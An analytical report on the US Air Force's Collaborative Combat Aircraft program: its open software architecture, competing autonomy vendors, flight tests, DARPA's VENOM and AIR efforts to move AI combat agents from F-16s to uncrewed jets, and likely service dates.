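On June 17, 2026, a month before the VENOM announcement, the Air Force ordered its first CCA into production and awarded separate contracts for their mission autonomy. By then, software companies had been flying their products on the prototypes for four months. Neither prototype had flown when Gagnon spoke in 2024 of getting CCA flying as quickly as possible. One first flew in August 2025 and the other in October (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*), but no AI agent flew a VENOM F-16 until July 2026.

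CCA therefore flew without any agent from VENOM. Another reason to doubt that it will need one later is that the Air Force is paying several companies to write this software, under contracts that let it drop the ones that fall behind.

### The aircraft and their job

The first batch, Increment 1, includes two jets, the General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance and the Anduril FQ-44A Fury. (F stands for fighter, Q for uncrewed, and a Y in front for prototype.) According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, the Air Force let all five original bidders compete for the production order, then stayed with the two whose prototypes were already flying. The exact price is classified, but Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's purchases of fighters and advanced aircraft, said it met the goal of about a third of the cost of an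 F-35 fighter, or roughly $30 million at most.

The Air Force wants these jets to carry out strikes, reconnaissance and jamming with little direction from the pilots they accompany. A pilot with two CCA flying ahead could use their sensors and missiles while staying farther from the enemy, and could send one somewhere too dangerous for a person. The F-22 is the first fighter due to work with them. AIAA's *USAF Considering Expanding CCA Pairing Capabilities Beyond F-22* (2025) lists the F-16 among the other types being considered, so some F-16 pilots may eventually command CCA, whatever happens to the six VENOM jets.

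Increment 2 is still at the concept stage, and the Air Force has not yet settled what its aircraft must be able to do. In December 2025 an Air Force spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2025) that nine companies were studying concepts, ranging from "affordable, attritable" aircraft, which are cheap enough to lose, to "more exquisite designs". In late July 2026 Helfrich said the studies had about ten months left, after which up to six companies could start early prototyping (DefenseScoop, 2026). FlightGlobal expects Increment 2 to include jets of several sizes with more combat capability than the first two.

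### Software sold separately

An aircraft maker traditionally supplies a combat jet and its software as one product. The original maker may then be the only company that can change the software, and the government may have to pay whatever the maker asks. With CCA, the Air Force buys the airframe from one company and can buy the mission autonomy from another, an approach it calls "software sold separately".

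This works only if any company's software can run on any company's aircraft. The Air Force therefore created the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned interface standard that separates two kinds of software. Flight autonomy handles basic flying, such as takeoff, landing and staying on a path, and keeps the aircraft safe. Mission autonomy does the rest. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen called it "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, which is preparing CCA for use by ordinary squadrons.

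Suppose an F-22 pilot tells a CCA to patrol a stretch of airspace. The mission autonomy plans a route, sets where the sensors point and sends the route to the flight autonomy. The flight autonomy moves the control surfaces to fly the route and sends back the aircraft's position, speed and remaining fuel, which the mission autonomy uses to adjust its plan. A-GRA defines the interface between the two, so the company that writes one doesn't need to know how the other company's code works.

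The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a set of briefing slides, assigns the work of putting one company's software on another's aircraft:

1. The aircraft maker builds the jet and its flight autonomy to comply with A-GRA.
2. The software company builds mission autonomy that complies with the same standard.
3. The aircraft maker installs the mission autonomy in the jet.

The two companies then test the combination in flight. If the Air Force later finds better mission autonomy, it can replace the software and keep the aircraft. It can also move software it likes to a new aircraft. Helfrich described the benefit as being "not locked into a single solution or a single vendor" in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*.

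Updates should also get easier. Engineers can change the tactics without touching the code that keeps the aircraft in the air, so they have less safety testing to repeat. The VENOM team had much the same reason to leave the F-16's core software alone.

Smith (2026) reports in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* that the Air Force published A-GRA in July 2026. Publication should help newcomers, who can design to the standard before they have a deal with an aircraft maker.

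The government's web page for the standard, Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, says that software can move between aircraft "in hours rather than months". That is plausible for software that engineers have already fitted to both aircraft, but the first fitting takes longer. Aviation Week had reported by September 2025 that the Air Force had picked Collins Aerospace and Shield AI to supply mission autonomy, but neither company's software flew on a CCA until February 2026. Some of that time went into getting the new aircraft to fly.

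The third step also involves a conflict of interest. Anduril and General Atomics both sell mission autonomy as well as aircraft, so the Air Force is relying on each of them to install a rival's product properly. A common standard makes deliberate delays easier to detect, but the Air Force will still have to monitor for them.

### Six companies or three

News reports differed on how many companies were competing to supply the software. Novelly (2026) wrote of "six other companies" in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*, while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* referred to "three other firms".

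The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists six companies that won places in a six-year vendor pool: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace (part of RTX) and Shield AI. Three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, also won funding to prepare software for Increment 1. The word "other" in the news reports is misleading because the two aircraft makers, Anduril and General Atomics, are both in the pool, and Anduril also received software funding.

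The funded competition has two six-month phases. Helfrich said the Air Force would keep two companies, or even one, after the first phase. By the end of the second, in summer 2027, a company must have software that meets the criteria for initial operating capability, the point at which new equipment is ready for its first real use. The Air Force will then name a primary provider for Increment 1. By early December 2026, with the first phase almost over, it did not appear to have announced a winner or dropped a company.

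Even after choosing a primary provider, the Air Force can buy licenses from any of the six companies at any time during the six years. It will pay the full license fee only if the software gives operators what they need, which it plans to judge partly from their feedback. A company that wins in 2027 and then stops improving its product could lose income and its place on the aircraft.

Companies' positions can change quickly, as Anduril's did. According to Defence Industry Europe, five companies worked on the software in near secrecy from 2024, and Anduril learned in mid-2025 that it had not made the next round. It was already rebuilding its software, Lattice, outside the Air Force's program, and it responded by investing more of its own money. The new version first flew on a CCA in February 2026, and four months later Anduril was one of the three funded companies.

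Anduril's entry is good evidence for the separate route, because the company paid for serious competing software itself in the hope of a large order. It also supports the case for VENOM a little, since Anduril started late and still got in. But Anduril makes one of the two aircraft and could test its software on it, which the companies working for DARPA can't easily do.

### What the prototypes have flown

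Public flight tests of mission autonomy on CCA began in February 2026 with fairly simple tasks. Collins' software, Sidekick, controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while a person on the ground sent it commands, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. General Atomics said the aircraft carried out the commands "with high accuracy". The flight tested whether the software could interpret orders and make the jet follow them, while a person still decided what the jet should do next.

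On February 24, Anduril used two companies' software on a single YFQ-44A flight. The aircraft took off and flew itself to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind software took over and completed a series of tests. Anduril then switched to its own software, Lattice, which repeated the tests before the aircraft landed. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) reported that Hivemind had completed every test point required to demonstrate full integration.

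Switching programs in flight is a demanding test of A-GRA, because the flight autonomy has to keep the jet safe while the software giving it instructions changes. It could also let the Air Force compare companies fairly, with the same aircraft doing the same tasks in the same weather. But the engineers had presumably installed and checked both programs before takeoff. Running software written for one maker's aircraft on the other's would be a harder test. That may have happened soon afterward, since Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* reported that Sidekick and Hivemind had each flown aircraft from both makers.

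Testing on the separate route has led to at least one serious accident. In April a YFQ-42A crashed in California shortly after takeoff. General Atomics stopped test flights of the type for about six weeks and resumed them in May with a software fix. Helfrich said the crash did not affect the decision to buy from both companies. The crash illustrates the advantage of having a pilot aboard, as the VENOM jets do.

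In July, the month of the first VENOM flights under agent control, a YFQ-44A over the Mojave Desert fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target, one that existed only as data. The Air Force says a human operator always decides whether to release a weapon. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes a buildup in which the team first carried inert weapons and then checked the data link between aircraft and missile in simulation. The shot was good evidence that a CCA can launch a missile on command. AIR is working on the separate problems of finding a real enemy and getting into position to shoot.

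In October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight, acting as what Stassis described as an airborne "quarterback". This came closer to the way the Air Force intends to fight. It went further than the February flights because a fighter pilot has to manage the CCA while flying another aircraft, whereas an operator on the ground has no other task.

In the November flights that Stassis reported, Hivemind carried out beyond-visual-range tactics with several CCA. These flights are the best evidence that CCA can do without VENOM. The VENOM team had described plans for multi-ship flights but had not announced any, so on the public record a commercial product reached this stage first, and did so on the aircraft that the Air Force is buying.

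How much this proves depends on the opposition. Software that can fly several jets through a planned attack on predictable targets may still be unable to cope with an enemy that jams their radar, sends out decoys and changes its plans. "Executing tactics" could describe either level of ability. It would help to know whether the opponents were free to react, how much the software knew about them in advance, and how often it won.

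### The Experimental Operations Unit and Emerald Flag

Jensen's unit is based at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada and is about the size of a squadron. Much of its work concerns problems that better tactical software wouldn't solve. In early April it finished an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California that tested ways to operate and maintain a CCA at a base an enemy might attack, according to Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme*.

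The unit has also practiced on an aircraft outside the CCA program, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat. *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the MQ-28 flew with a crewed F-15EX fighter and took part in a trial of forward arming and refueling, in which a small ground team away from the main base gets an aircraft ready to fly again. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is working with the unit on an AI assistant for the debriefings after CCA missions. Human pilots rely on debriefings to learn from one another, but a CCA can't explain what it did.

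On December 3, Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that four CCA, two of each type, had flown from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag. The trip was about 1,785 miles, and neither type can refuel in the air. The exercise brings together crewed and uncrewed aircraft and focuses heavily on the networks that connect them.

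Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, said in September that this would be the first time CCA had joined a combined force of older and newer fighters in an attack on enemy air power. "It'll be small," he said. He wanted to learn, among other things, whether the radio and the button for designating a target worked. He also hoped that pilots would start to trust the aircraft.

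The Air Force had released no results from Emerald Flag by early December. Even a very successful exercise would mostly be evidence that CCA can fit into a larger force, since Bartlett's questions were about connections and trust more than about whether the software can make better decisions than an opponent. The 96th Test Wing, which has done most of the VENOM flying, also leads Emerald Flag, so its people could pass lessons from one program to the other without a formal agreement.

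### Could VENOM still serve later software?

VENOM's supporters can accept nearly all of this. Their best reply is that the first mission autonomy will do simpler things than AIR is attempting, so the F-16s could still supply the autonomy that comes after it.

Early remarks from industry fit this. Ryan Bunge, who runs the part of Collins responsible for Sidekick, told FlightGlobal that the company was focusing on the Air Force's "early priorities in aviating and navigating", which are the basics of flight. The schedule also favors modest software, because a company trying to meet the Air Force's criteria by summer 2027 has good reason to leave the hardest problems for later.

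A CCA can be useful with modest software because the pilot of the crewed fighter does much of the thinking. That job gets harder as the number of aircraft grows. Trevithick and Altman cite an Air Force general's warning that pilots controlling future CCA could be overwhelmed by data. The more a CCA can do on its own, the less its pilot has to read and decide, so there should be demand for the kind of tactical software AIR is trying to build.

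But the first generation of software is also improving. Bunge also said that Collins was "rapidly pivoting to more tactical applications", and by November a competitor's software was flying tactics for combat beyond visual range. The known work on AIR runs until February 2028, when STR's contract ends. By then the CCA companies will have had two years of flight tests on the real aircraft, and at the current pace the gap between their software and AIR's could be small or gone.

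Officials have left open a role for VENOM but have not committed to one. Helfrich said of the software that "what you get on day one, that's just the first step". Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that the competition "keeps the door open for the breakthroughs necessary to maintain air superiority". Both remarks could refer to a later contribution from DARPA, but they could equally refer to improvements from Shield AI or Collins. In its June announcement, the Air Force credited "decades of responsible, semi-autonomous flight development" and did not name VENOM, AIR or DARPA.

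An agent from AIR would have to beat software that already had years of use on CCA, even in Increment 2, which looks like the natural opening because the Air Force has yet to decide what it wants. A-GRA is meant partly to let software move from one aircraft to another, and the companies in Increment 1 can use it to bring their products into Increment 2. Open Arsenal lists a test with Increment 2 in mind in which Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ aircraft used Hivemind to fly a combat patrol and target engagement maneuvers.

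An agent developed on the F-16s would have a better chance as one part of a larger product. Mission autonomy involves many tasks, and a company could use the agent for the missile fight while keeping its own software for routes and formations. The license terms encourage this, because better combat performance can earn the company more of the fee. There would also be time to do it, since the vendor pool lasts until mid-2032, more than four years after STR's work for DARPA is due to end.

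Lockheed Martin is the obvious company to try this because it is the only publicly known AIR contractor that is also in the CCA pool. But it isn't one of the three companies with Increment 1 funding, and it is unclear whether it is still working on AIR. BAE Systems, STR, and the team of EpiSci and PhysicsAI are outside the pool, so they would need to supply one of its six members or win a new Air Force contract.

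## Whether software proved on a crewed F-16 will work on an uncrewed aircraft

A company that put an AIR agent into its CCA software would need the agent to fight well from an unfamiliar aircraft. Valpiani told Aerospace America in July that plans call for moving AIR's "advanced AI-based combat agents" to the CCA program once the live flights are complete and AIR ends. His statement goes further than DARPA's July release, which refers only to the capabilities AIR advances. DARPA has put more than $132 million into AIR, according to budget documents the magazine cites, well above the $70 million it planned in 2022.

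### What would have to carry over

Much of what DARPA could learn on the F-16s is not specific to that aircraft. Tactics depend heavily on missiles, radars and geometry, so a good moment to fire from an F-16 may also be a good moment to fire from another jet with the same missile. Training methods and simulations of enemy weapons should also apply to other aircraft, as should the test procedure, which Valpiani said will follow the way human pilots train, from one-on-one dogfights up to four against four. Some of the pilots' trust in the software might carry over, although a pilot who has watched an agent from inside the cockpit may feel differently about sending orders to one twenty miles away.

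The most obvious difference is how the aircraft fly. An agent that has learned how long an F-16 takes to reverse course will misjudge its timing in a jet that turns more slowly. A CCA may also have different sensors and a slower computer. Its orders arrive over a radio link that an enemy can jam, whereas a VENOM pilot can switch the agent on or off from the cockpit. Nobody aboard a CCA can take over if the agent makes a mistake.

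### From the simulator to the X-62A

An agent has to work outside the simulator before it can move from one aircraft to another. Most of the public evidence on whether agents can do so comes from ACE.

In August 2020, AI won all five simulated dogfights against a human F-16 pilot. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the agents had not yet learned the training rules human pilots follow, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, then ACE's program manager, said in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the X-62A let the team skip planned tests on small aircraft and save a year or more.

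EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and Johns Hopkins flew agents on the X-62A in December 2022, against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. More flights followed in April 2023. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *AI-Piloted Aviation* explains that the laboratory also built the software framework that made it easy to run agents of different designs on the aircraft.

In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks fighting a real F-16 with a human pilot. It flew defensively at first, while the team gained confidence in its safety, and then attacked. The jets flew at up to 1,200 miles an hour and came within 2,000 feet of each other. Two pilots aboard the X-62A monitored it and switched between agents but never had to take over.

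The X-62A team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Test Pilot School flies the aircraft. Line count is a poor measure of difficulty, and some of the changes probably added abilities instead of fixing faults. But the team made this many changes to fly an F-16 even after training its agents in F-16 simulations, so adapting the software to a CCA would probably require many changes too.

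Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an engineer's account of the company's part in ACE, describes one of the changes. Pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, and they suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance. The engineers built the rule into the training, and the agent flew more precisely and safely in the next tests. The engineer concluded more broadly that simulation and real flight "do not match one-to-one".

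Nobody has published how well the agents fought. Hefron and Valpiani, who then ran the Test Pilot School, declined to tell reporters how often the X-62A had beaten the F-16. Hefron said the purpose was to show that the team could test agents safely. Shield AI says that, to be ready to fly, an agent needed a kill rate above 90 percent in offensive matches and a death rate below 10 percent in defensive ones. An agent could have met this standard in the simulator and then won only half its fights in the air without contradicting anything the program has released. ACE is therefore good evidence that an agent can control a real fighter safely at close range, but weak evidence about how much of its fighting skill carried over from the simulator.

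A later project on the same aircraft, Have Remy, tested the move from simulation to real flight more directly. Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin trained agents to dodge missiles in simulations that they deliberately simplified and randomized. Randomizing means changing simulated conditions, such as how quickly the jet responds to a command, from run to run so that the real jet's behavior should fall within the range the agent has practiced.

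Aerospace America reported that at least five agents flew against simulated missiles in about half a dozen flights in the fall of 2025. According to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026), the agents had trained on billions of simulated missions and covered more than 100 test points in the air. Because some of the missiles were impossible to evade, the participants wanted to know whether the agents behaved in the air as they had in simulation. The three participants who spoke to the magazine all thought the method had worked, though one was a manager at the company that built the agents. Neither account gives a figure for how closely the flights matched the simulations.

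Two of the Air Force participants, Wang and Wu, expect Have Remy to contribute to AIR. That would be useful because engineers could widen the random range to include jets that accelerate and turn like a CCA.

### Finding the opponent

ACE's agents also received the opponent's data directly, which an enemy won't provide, so they did not have to collect it with sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) puts this input at fewer than 100 parameters, whereas real sensors can produce megabits of data every second.

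Valpiani called the information on the X-62A "perfect" and said the VENOM jets would differ because their agents must use "exactly the same sensors" as the rest of the F-16 fleet. He overstated the case when he said that all earlier DARPA and Air Force research on AI combat autonomy had used some simulation in place of the real experience. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School had flown the infrared intercepts that Ryan later reported, though it did not reveal them until August. After three months of integration and ground testing, the X-62A made 27 intercepts of a live T-38 over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company did not say whether the T-38 tried to get away.

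Using ordinary F-16 sensors clearly helps an agent that will stay in F-16s, but it helps less if the agent will be moved to a CCA, which may have a different radar. Engineers could reduce this problem by converting the sensor data into a standard list of nearby aircraft, with estimated positions and speeds, before passing it to the agent. The same agent could then work with many sensors. But different sensors make different errors, and an agent that had learned how long to rely on an F-16 radar's last estimate might rely on another radar's for too long.

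### Software that has changed aircraft

The Air Force has moved simpler autonomy software between uncrewed aircraft since 2021. Its Skyborg program developed a government-owned "autonomy core" that first flew on a Kratos UTAP-22 on April 29, 2021. Breaking Defense's *Skyborg AI Flies Second Drone; Demos ‘Portability’* reported that it flew on a General Atomics MQ-20 eight weeks later. Both aircraft used the same software release, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Successful Test Fight of Skyborg Autonomy Core System* (2021). That October, Skyborg flew two MQ-20s that communicated with each other to coordinate their flight, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

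That is solid evidence of portability, but Skyborg's core handled flying, navigation and communication, which depend less on an aircraft's exact performance than combat does. A jet that turns a little wide on patrol can correct its course, but the same error in a fight could get it shot down.

The closest precedent for AIR's plan came in July 2023, when AI agents developed by the Air Force Research Laboratory flew an uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie for three hours. The agents had matured through millions of hours of simulation, ten sorties on the X-62A and hardware tests with the XQ-58A, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (2023). Mobility Engineering Technology's *AI Algorithms Fly Uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie Drone for Three Hour Sortie* describes them as the same algorithms that flew the X-62A in December 2022. If so, the laboratory took less than eight months to move from a crewed F-16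 to an uncrewed jet. But "algorithms" could mean either a training method or a finished agent, and engineers had a chance to make changes during the hardware tests before the flight.

Two Air Force articles differ on what the Valkyrie flight meant for CCA. In Eglin Air Force Base's *AI successfully pilots XQ-58 aircraft at Eglin*, Colonel Tucker Hamilton said it opened the way to combat skills "immediately transferrable to the CCA program". In the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*, the same sentence ends with "other autonomy programs" instead. Both versions are about agents that developers could build later, so neither shows that the agents aboard the Valkyrie were ready for a CCA.

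Shield AI has taken its software furthest, from the X-62A under ACE to the CCA prototypes. In December 2025 its Hivemind software also flew two BQM-177As, uncrewed jets that the Navy normally uses as targets. A virtual F/A-18 directed them to defend patrol areas against two simulated enemy aircraft, according to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft*. Hivemind's first CCA flight was more modest, covering mid-mission updates and "initial operational behaviours", according to Joint Forces News' *Hivemind Completes First CCA Flight Test*.

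It's unclear how much code the dogfighting agents share with the software on the CCA, but Shield AI says it uses the same development methods across its programs. This indirectly supports the case for VENOM, because it suggests that a DARPA program on a crewed F-16 can help a company become a CCA supplier even if DARPA never transfers an agent.

### How much skill an agent loses

Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, measured in simulation how much worse an agent fights when it changes aircraft, which none of these flights measured. They trained an agent only on the F-16, in one-on-one fights beyond visual range against an opponent that followed fixed rules. Then, without further training, they had the agent fight 960 times in each of five aircraft.

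The agent commanded changes in heading, altitude and speed, and controlled when to fire. A separate flight controller turned those commands into movements of the control surfaces and throttle. Sun and Tan ran the test once with a controller tuned to each aircraft and once with the F-16's controller in every aircraft.

| Aircraft | Win rate with its own controller | Win rate with the F-16's controller |
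|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% |

Across the four unfamiliar aircraft, the agent won an average of 45.5 percent of its fights with the right controllers and 13.2 percent with the F-16's. The differences in results between aircraft are partly due to the aircraft themselves, since a simple rule-based pilot also did best in the F-22.

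These results support separating tactics from basic flying, as A-GRA does. ACE's agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, according to Search. Such an agent learns both to handle an F-16 and to fight in one, so it would probably do worse in a different jet than an agent that learned only tactics. Training on several aircraft also helped. A second agent that practiced on all five won 55.3 percent of its fights on average, compared with 47.0 percent for the first, and did better even in the F-16.

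Sun and Tan simplified the radars and missiles, modeled jamming incompletely and let the simulator choose the targets. They could recover only summary results from the experiment. I trust the large gap between the two controllers more than any single win rate, but real flights are needed to show whether software proved on a crewed F-16 will work on an uncrewed aircraft.

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes real flights of a much smaller aircraft. The researchers trained an interceptor's controller in simulation, but it performed poorly in its first flights. They couldn't tell whether the problem was the controller or the system that perceived the target, so they gave the controller a virtual target instead. It then flew much as it had in simulation, in six engagements with a stationary target and eight with a moving one.

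Some of the remaining problems were ordinary mismatches between training and flight. In earlier flights, the controller received data 10 to 20 times a second, but it had been trained on data arriving 40 to 50 times a second. Each simulated engagement also stopped at the interception, so the controller had never learned what to do afterward. In real flight, it passed through the virtual target and then maneuvered hard to find it again. Moving from an F-16 to a CCA could cause similar problems, since the computers and data links may run at different speeds.

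The X-62A could provide a step between the VENOM F-16s and an uncrewed aircraft. It can imitate other aircraft, so an agent could practice flying something like a CCA with a safety pilot still aboard. The VENOM jets can't imitate other aircraft because they are standard F-16s.

### What a pilot aboard rules out

Hard turns are one thing that a pilot's presence could restrict. In a level turn at constant speed, the radius is

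r = v² / (g√(n² − 1))

where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *n* is the load factor. At 250 meters per second, about 560 miles an hour, an aircraft turns in a radius of about 920 meters at 7 g and 712 meters at 9 g. Reversing course takes about 11.6 seconds at 7 g and 9 seconds at 9 g.

If the VENOM team limited an agent to 7 g to protect a pilot who was only watching, the agent could still practice 9 g turns in simulation. But VENOM flights would not test whether the simulator modeled those turns correctly, so developers would have to find out on the uncrewed jet.

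A CCA might instead be built to withstand fewer g than an F-16, because it has to be cheap and a lighter structure is one way to save money. If it could pull only 5 g, its turn radius at the same speed would be about 1,300 meters. Its flight autonomy could block any tighter turn, which would protect the jet but leave it hundreds of meters from the position predicted by an agent developed on the F-16.

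Some of the lost maneuvers might be useful. Wang recalled a Have Remy agent that, to go left, banked right and pushed the nose away, which left the crew "kind of floating" out of their seats under negative g. The safety filter that Singletary and colleagues flew on the same aircraft would have blocked this, because it allowed nothing below 0.2 g. That limit is sensible with people aboard, but on an uncrewed jet it might rule out a good way to dodge a missile.

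The F-16's pilot is also the last safeguard. With no pilot aboard, a CCA's flight autonomy would have to do more. An agent that needed the pilot to intervene once in 50 flights would be good enough for research on an F-16, but it would be a serious problem on a CCA unless the flight autonomy caught the mistake.

### Whether AIR's agents follow A-GRA

DARPA does not mention A-GRA in its description of AIR or in the July release, and there seems to be no public statement on whether the agents follow it.

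If they do, an agent should already accept the kind of data that a CCA provides and return the kind of orders it expects. That would save a lot of work, though not all of it. Anduril credited A-GRA for how quickly the company got separately developed software running on its CCA, but still called the job "a significant technical endeavour" in Joint Forces News' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software*. That compatibility would also suggest that DARPA was making practical preparations for CCA, not just naming it as a possible customer.

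If they don't, engineers would have to write software that translates between the agent and the aircraft. This might be fairly easy for an agent that chooses headings and speeds, but one that works the stick and throttle would probably need retraining. A company in the CCA vendor pool could do either as part of its own product, so the result would be delay and expense more than failure.

Even an agent that followed the standard would benefit from training for its new aircraft. Sun and Tan's F-16 agent sent commands through the same interface in every jet, to a controller matched to that jet, and won 22 percent of its fights in the F/A-18. The agent trained on all five aircraft won 34 percent.

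## When AI-flown combat aircraft could enter service

In July, neither DARPA nor the Air Force gave a date for operational use, and nobody has announced a plan to send the VENOM F-16s, or others converted the same way, to fighter squadrons. They are test aircraft, so they will probably never enter service. But one can estimate when their software might be ready for an aircraft that will.

### VENOM's record so far

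The only public timetable for the next stage came in August 2026, when Highland gave Shephard an estimate of 12 to 24 months for the move to multi-ship flights, or between August 2027 and August 2028. The estimate is loose, and it covers a type of test rather than entry into service. Two jets might fly together well before August 2027, with the larger fights coming at the end of the period, or the first pair might not fly until 2028. By early December, neither agency appeared to have given a newer or more precise estimate.

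VENOM has already missed one target. The first three F-16s reached Eglin in April 2024. A year later, King wrote that a fully modified jet would be ready to begin testing "possibly within only 18 months" of their arrival, which Air & Space Forces Magazine calculated as October 2025. The first flights took place about eight months after that, in June 2026.

The delay may have been shorter. King described ground tests of a fully modified jet as a step before the flights, so "begin testing" could have meant those ground tests, which took months. The October date was also more a hope than a commitment. But the work was slow. In the spring of 2025, technicians were still modifying the first three jets, which had been at Eglin for a year.

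Neither agency has acknowledged or explained the delay. A delay of a few months is ordinary for a research program, but if AIR's multi-ship flights also came eight months late, they would start between April 2028 and April 2029, after STR's AIR contract ends.

### The dates for CCA

CCA's schedule is easier to judge because the Air Force is buying the aircraft and has published targets. *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)*, a 2024 Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, reported that the Air Force planned to decide on production in fiscal 2026 and to have "a fully operational capability before the end of the decade".

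The Air Force met the first of those dates by awarding the contracts on June 17, 2026, before fiscal 2026 ended on September 30. The awards were on time under the 2024 plan, though the Air Force described them as four months ahead of schedule.

The June contracts cover both final development and production, but Aviation Week reported that month that the Air Force expected to award production in fiscal 2027, once Congress enacted the budget. The companies have apparently agreed on terms for building the jets but must wait for some of the money.

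Anduril's Ohio plant finished its first YFQ-44A on July 27 (Stassis, 2026, *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*). In September, the Air Force took delivery of a new FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada (Singsit, 2026, *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*). This is the closest thing to a first delivery on the public record. The missing Y in the jet's designation doesn't prove that it came from a production batch, because the Air Force decided in June to drop the letter from the aircraft already in testing too.

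Before delivered aircraft can enter service, a squadron needs trained people, spare parts, weapons and reliable software. The Experimental Operations Unit is the closest the Air Force has to an operational CCA unit, and the Air Force doesn't seem to have published a date for the first regular squadron.

The firmest deadline is summer 2027, for the software. When Frank Kendall was Air Force secretary, he expected the first CCA to be ready for combat in 2028, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The two dates are compatible, since they leave some months to train people and take delivery of more jets. But the June announcement did not repeat the 2028 date, so that date is better treated as an old forecast than as a current promise.

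Recent flights suggest that 2028 is possible. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the first multi-ship CCA flight took place on October 26, a few weeks after the F-22 demonstration. If Highland's window marks the start of multi-ship flying for the VENOM jets, they will begin 10 to 22 months after the CCAs they are meant to help.

### How soon Increment 2 could follow

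Novelly's *Up to six designs could move ahead* (2026) reported that the concept work for Increment 2 could end by May 2027. But Helfrich gave no date for the prototype contracts that would follow and did not say whether all the surviving designs could go forward, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force plans downselect for second CCA batch next year* (2026).

Increment 1's schedule is a rough guide to Increment 2's. Anduril and General Atomics won their Increment 1 prototype contracts in April 2024. The first prototype flew 16 months later, and the Air Force awarded production contracts 26 months after the prototype contracts. If it awarded Increment 2 prototype contracts in June 2027 and kept the same pace, the first aircraft would fly around October 2028 and production contracts would follow around August 2029.

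Those dates are probably optimistic. In Increment 1, the Air Force narrowed the field from five companies to two in about three months. Breaking Defense reported the nine Increment 2 concept awards in December 2025, so the concept stage will have lasted at least 17 months if it ends in May 2027.

Engines could cause further delays. The Air Force is paying four companies to develop small engines and two to develop larger ones, with 5,000 to 6,000 pounds of thrust. John Sneden, who heads its propulsion directorate, told reporters that the larger engines could be completely new designs or based on existing ones. An aircraft that needed a new engine could easily take longer than the Increment 1 jets did.

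The Air Force could save time by choosing a simple design for Increment 2. It first imagined a stealthy, high-end aircraft, but war games suggested that large numbers of cheaper ones would be more valuable in the Pacific, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*. A cheaper design might need better tactical software because it would have less stealth to protect it.

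### Bigger targets for the fleet

The best-known target, 1,000 CCA, began as a planning assumption. Rosenberg's *Aiming high* reports that Kendall announced it in March 2023. He allowed two CCA for each of 200 planned next-generation fighters, or 400 in total, and presumably meant the rest to fly with other types of aircraft. He set no deadline for reaching the target.

As of June 2026 the Air Force still wanted about 1,000 CCA eventually, but its targets with deadlines have been smaller. In 2024 Kendall expected to order more than 100 Increment 1 aircraft within five years. By June 2026 the Air Force wanted more than 150 CCA by the end of the decade.

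The goal rose again on September 14, when Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the service intended to have at least 500 autonomous aircraft by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Vengeance and Fury*). Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, specifies that these are CCA. The Air Force wants another 500 drones to succeed its MQ-9s, larger, slower aircraft used for surveillance and strikes.

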